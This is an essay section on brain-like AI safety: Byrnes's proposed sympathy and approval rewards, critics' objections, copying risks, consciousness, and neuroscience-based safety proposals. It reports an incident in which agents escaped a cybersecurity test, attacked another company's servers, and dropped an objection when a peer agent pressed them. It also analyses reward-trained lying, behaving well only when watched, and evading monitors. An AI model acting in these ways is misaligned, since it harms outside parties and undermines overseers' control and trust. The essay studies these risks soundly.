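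Some readers of Byrnes's 2025 post questioned how much the learning system does alone. Byrnes had noted that a person can learn to drive in about a week. The readers replied that new drivers already have inherited visual and motor abilities and years of everyday experience, and that engineers have spent a century adapting roads to human drivers. If learning depends heavily on inherited abilities, a copied learning system would be less capable than Byrnes expects, and so less immediately dangerous.

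Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning. Byrnes accepts that the answer depends on the definition. The brain does use it if the term covers any process that makes rewarded behaviour more common, but not if it covers only today's algorithms. The safety argument depends only on the weaker claim that innate signals strongly influence what an animal comes to want. This still leaves a large role for culture, since people with much the same drives have developed very different moral codes.

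Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also endorses the split. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals for different parts of the cortex. Anthony Zador applies a similar idea to current AI in The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026). In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and attacked the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote that they shouldn't do unauthorised harm, then resumed work when another urged it to continue.

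Zador says the agents knew the attack was wrong but didn't care, meaning that the information was somewhere inside them but didn't change what they did. In animals, a small set of drives keeps control over a much larger system, and Zador thinks AI needs something similar. The incident shows why such control would be valuable, but not that human-like drives would provide it. People also drop their objections when colleagues press them, and a strong desire for approval could make that more likely.

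Language models usually follow instructions sensibly even though they weren't built with a hypothalamus, which is another difficulty for Byrnes. He attributes this to their training, which consists mainly of imitating human text, and doesn't expect the same behavior from a brain-like system that learns from rewards. In *My AGI safety research*, a December update, Byrnes (2026) still expects the main danger to come from a learning algorithm like the cortex's, which he considers more powerful than language models.

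Safety may not require human-like motives. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. For example, an AI might accept shutdown orders for a reason no person would have, and its operators would be satisfied as long as it always accepted them. If Carlsmith is right, engineers could make AI safe without first working out how the brain produces kindness.

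### Designing social drives

Byrnes has increasingly worked on the reward itself. In the 2025 post, Byrnes complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have only a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. Byrnes is interested in human social drives because they seem to be, in the words of *Reward Function Design*, an "existence proof" that a reward can produce an agent that isn't ruthless.

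Honesty is hard to train with rewards, for example, because programmers can punish only the lies they detect. Suppose an AI gains 0.3 points for every lie, detected or not, loses 1 point for each lie that is detected, and gets nothing for honesty. If people detect half its lies, lying scores an average of 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is worse than the zero it gets for honesty. If the AI improves until people detect only one lie in ten, the average rises to 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, which is better than honesty. The reward is the same, but it now trains the more capable AI to lie.

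Byrnes's main hypothesis about human kindness involves a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus, which he calls the "compassion / spite circuit" in a 2025 post, *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*. Nobody has identified these cells. Byrnes thinks they produce two useful rewards. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend approves of you and unpleasant to think that they disapprove, and over time it produces pride in being a certain kind of person.

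In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes examined what would happen if programmers gave an AI these rewards. Sympathy alone could be disastrous, since a powerful AI that wanted only to maximise pleasure might keep everyone permanently drugged. Approval should work against this by making the AI care about honesty and people's wishes. Byrnes would leave out the matching human drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to provoke fights.

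Byrnes discusses three ways the plan could fail. The AI might care about the wrong things. Human sympathy responds to cues such as faces and speech, and an AI using similar cues might ignore some people or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It might also behave well only while people could catch it misbehaving. Finally, it might follow society's norms while gradually changing them until they permitted what it wanted.

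The second failure is the lying problem again, but Byrnes suggests a possible solution. People sometimes act to deserve the approval of Jesus or a fictional character, whom they can't deceive or brainwash. If an AI took pride in honesty itself, a lower chance of getting caught wouldn't make it more likely to lie. Byrnes thinks such motives can persist despite a large difference in power, but only under the right conditions. An AI that dislikes confusion and enjoys understanding things might come to take pride in finding and sharing the truth.

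Byrnes currently prefers this plan to the alternatives, although he expects it to fail. In comments on the 2025 post about human intuitions, he reported "strong concerns" that Approval Reward won't work in AI. The work so far consists of hypotheses about the brain and arguments about possible AI systems. Nobody has shown that an artificial agent with these rewards stays kind as it becomes more capable.

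### Power and copying

People with normal social drives still cheat, start wars and abuse their authority, so a perfect copy of human motives would include the motives for doing these things. Institutions limit the damage partly because people have roughly comparable power and can punish one another. Human behaviour under those limits is therefore a poor guide to what an AI would do without them.

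Copying would weaken the limits further. Suppose one person in a hundred would abuse complete power. Among a thousand different people there would be about ten abusers and 990 others who could resist them. A thousand copies of one person would probably all be trustworthy, but there would be a 1% chance that they were all abusers. Copies might also sympathise most with one another, because people usually sympathise more with those who seem similar to them.

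Upbringing may not solve this. Byrnes compares programmers to parents, who can influence a child at home but have much less control once the child has lived for years in a distant city. A brain-like AI would also keep learning after its release. If programmers fix its values permanently, those values may fit badly with a changed world, but if they let the values develop, nobody can be sure where they will end up.

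Whole-brain emulation would avoid part of the problem, since an accurate emulation would start with a particular person's drives. But Byrnes notes that emulations would pose some of the same risks, particularly from unequal power and new technology. An emulated person who could think much faster than everyone else would be in a situation no human has experienced.

### Partial imitation

Researchers may learn enough to build a capable brain-like system before they learn how to make it care about people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a version of this concern in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that work towards whole-brain emulation could first produce neuromorphic AI, which uses some of the brain's mechanisms without reproducing all of it, and that this kind of AI might be especially unsafe.

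In *Challenges for safe and beneficial brain-like AGI*, Byrnes expects brain-like general AI long before whole-brain emulation, and thinks its builders will probably still be unsure how to give it kind motives. Engineers could build it with limited knowledge, because a learning algorithm can acquire abilities that nobody understands in detail. *"Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" series just finished* compares the knowledge they would need to knowing how to train an image-recognition network.

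The whole-brain architecture approach is supposed to include every region, which should make a missing hypothalamus obvious. But progress has been uneven, and much of the attention has gone to the hippocampus, neocortex, basal ganglia and amygdala, all of which belong to Byrnes's Learning Subsystem. The wiring map also relies mainly on rodent data for regions below the neocortex, so a design for the human hypothalamus would start largely from the anatomy of an animal with different social drives.

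Stub-driven development could add to the risk. To test the rest of the system, developers would need a stand-in for the hypothalamus, and the simplest is a line of code that rewards finishing the task, which is the kind of artificial drive Byrnes warns about. If the system performed well, they would have little commercial reason to replace the stub with something more human. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative could reduce this risk by requiring a reviewed design for the social drives before anyone assembles the learning components at scale.

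### Consciousness

Some theories tie consciousness to particular features of the brain, such as signals that return to earlier stages of processing, or a shared workspace that broadcasts information to the rest of the brain. If one of these theories is right, copying the feature it describes could strengthen the case that an AI is conscious. Copying human emotions, one of the options Byrnes considers for producing sympathy, would also raise the question of whether the AI could suffer.

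*Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* (Hoel, 2026) proposes that engineers choose structures that give an AI as little potential for consciousness as possible, so that no current or future theory could classify it as conscious. They wouldn't have to find out which theory is correct. But to meet this goal, a brain-like design might have to give up some of the features that make it brain-like.

### Safety proposals from neuroscience

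In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues argue more broadly that neuroscience could help make AI safer. They reason that the brain's architecture and learning methods enable people to cope well with unfamiliar situations, explore without taking too many risks, understand what others mean beyond their literal words, and cooperate. Their roadmap evaluates several ways to use neuroscience for AI safety but mostly describes research for others to carry out.

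No published experiment appears to have directly tested the roadmap's proposals as safety measures. The table lists the closest results from work described earlier, some of it older than the roadmap.

| Proposal | Closest result | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the brain's representations, processing and architecture | Kidnapped robot system | Recovery from a situation absent from its training |
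| Build sensory and motor systems by imitating brain data and bodies | TRIBE v2 | Prediction of brain responses |
| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Brain-MoE | Accuracy on public tests |
| Use neuroscience methods to interpret AI | Interference with the modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model | What each module contributed |
| Scale up architectures based on human cognition | GPT-4 planner | Problems solved and illegal moves |

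The planner comes closest to a safety result, because its monitor stopped it from proposing illegal moves. But the monitor enforced the rules of a puzzle, which are short and completely clear, unlike rules about harming people. A capable agent might also have reasons to get around its monitor. The robot's recovery is a modest example of coping with the unexpected, although its camera may explain the improvement better than its hippocampal layout.

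Researchers could test the claim about values more directly by training two agents with the same learning system, data and tasks, and adding a reward based on sympathy or approval to only one. They would then put both in new situations where an agent could benefit from deceiving a person without being found out. Repeating the test with more capable agents would show whether any difference lasts as the agents get better at avoiding detection.
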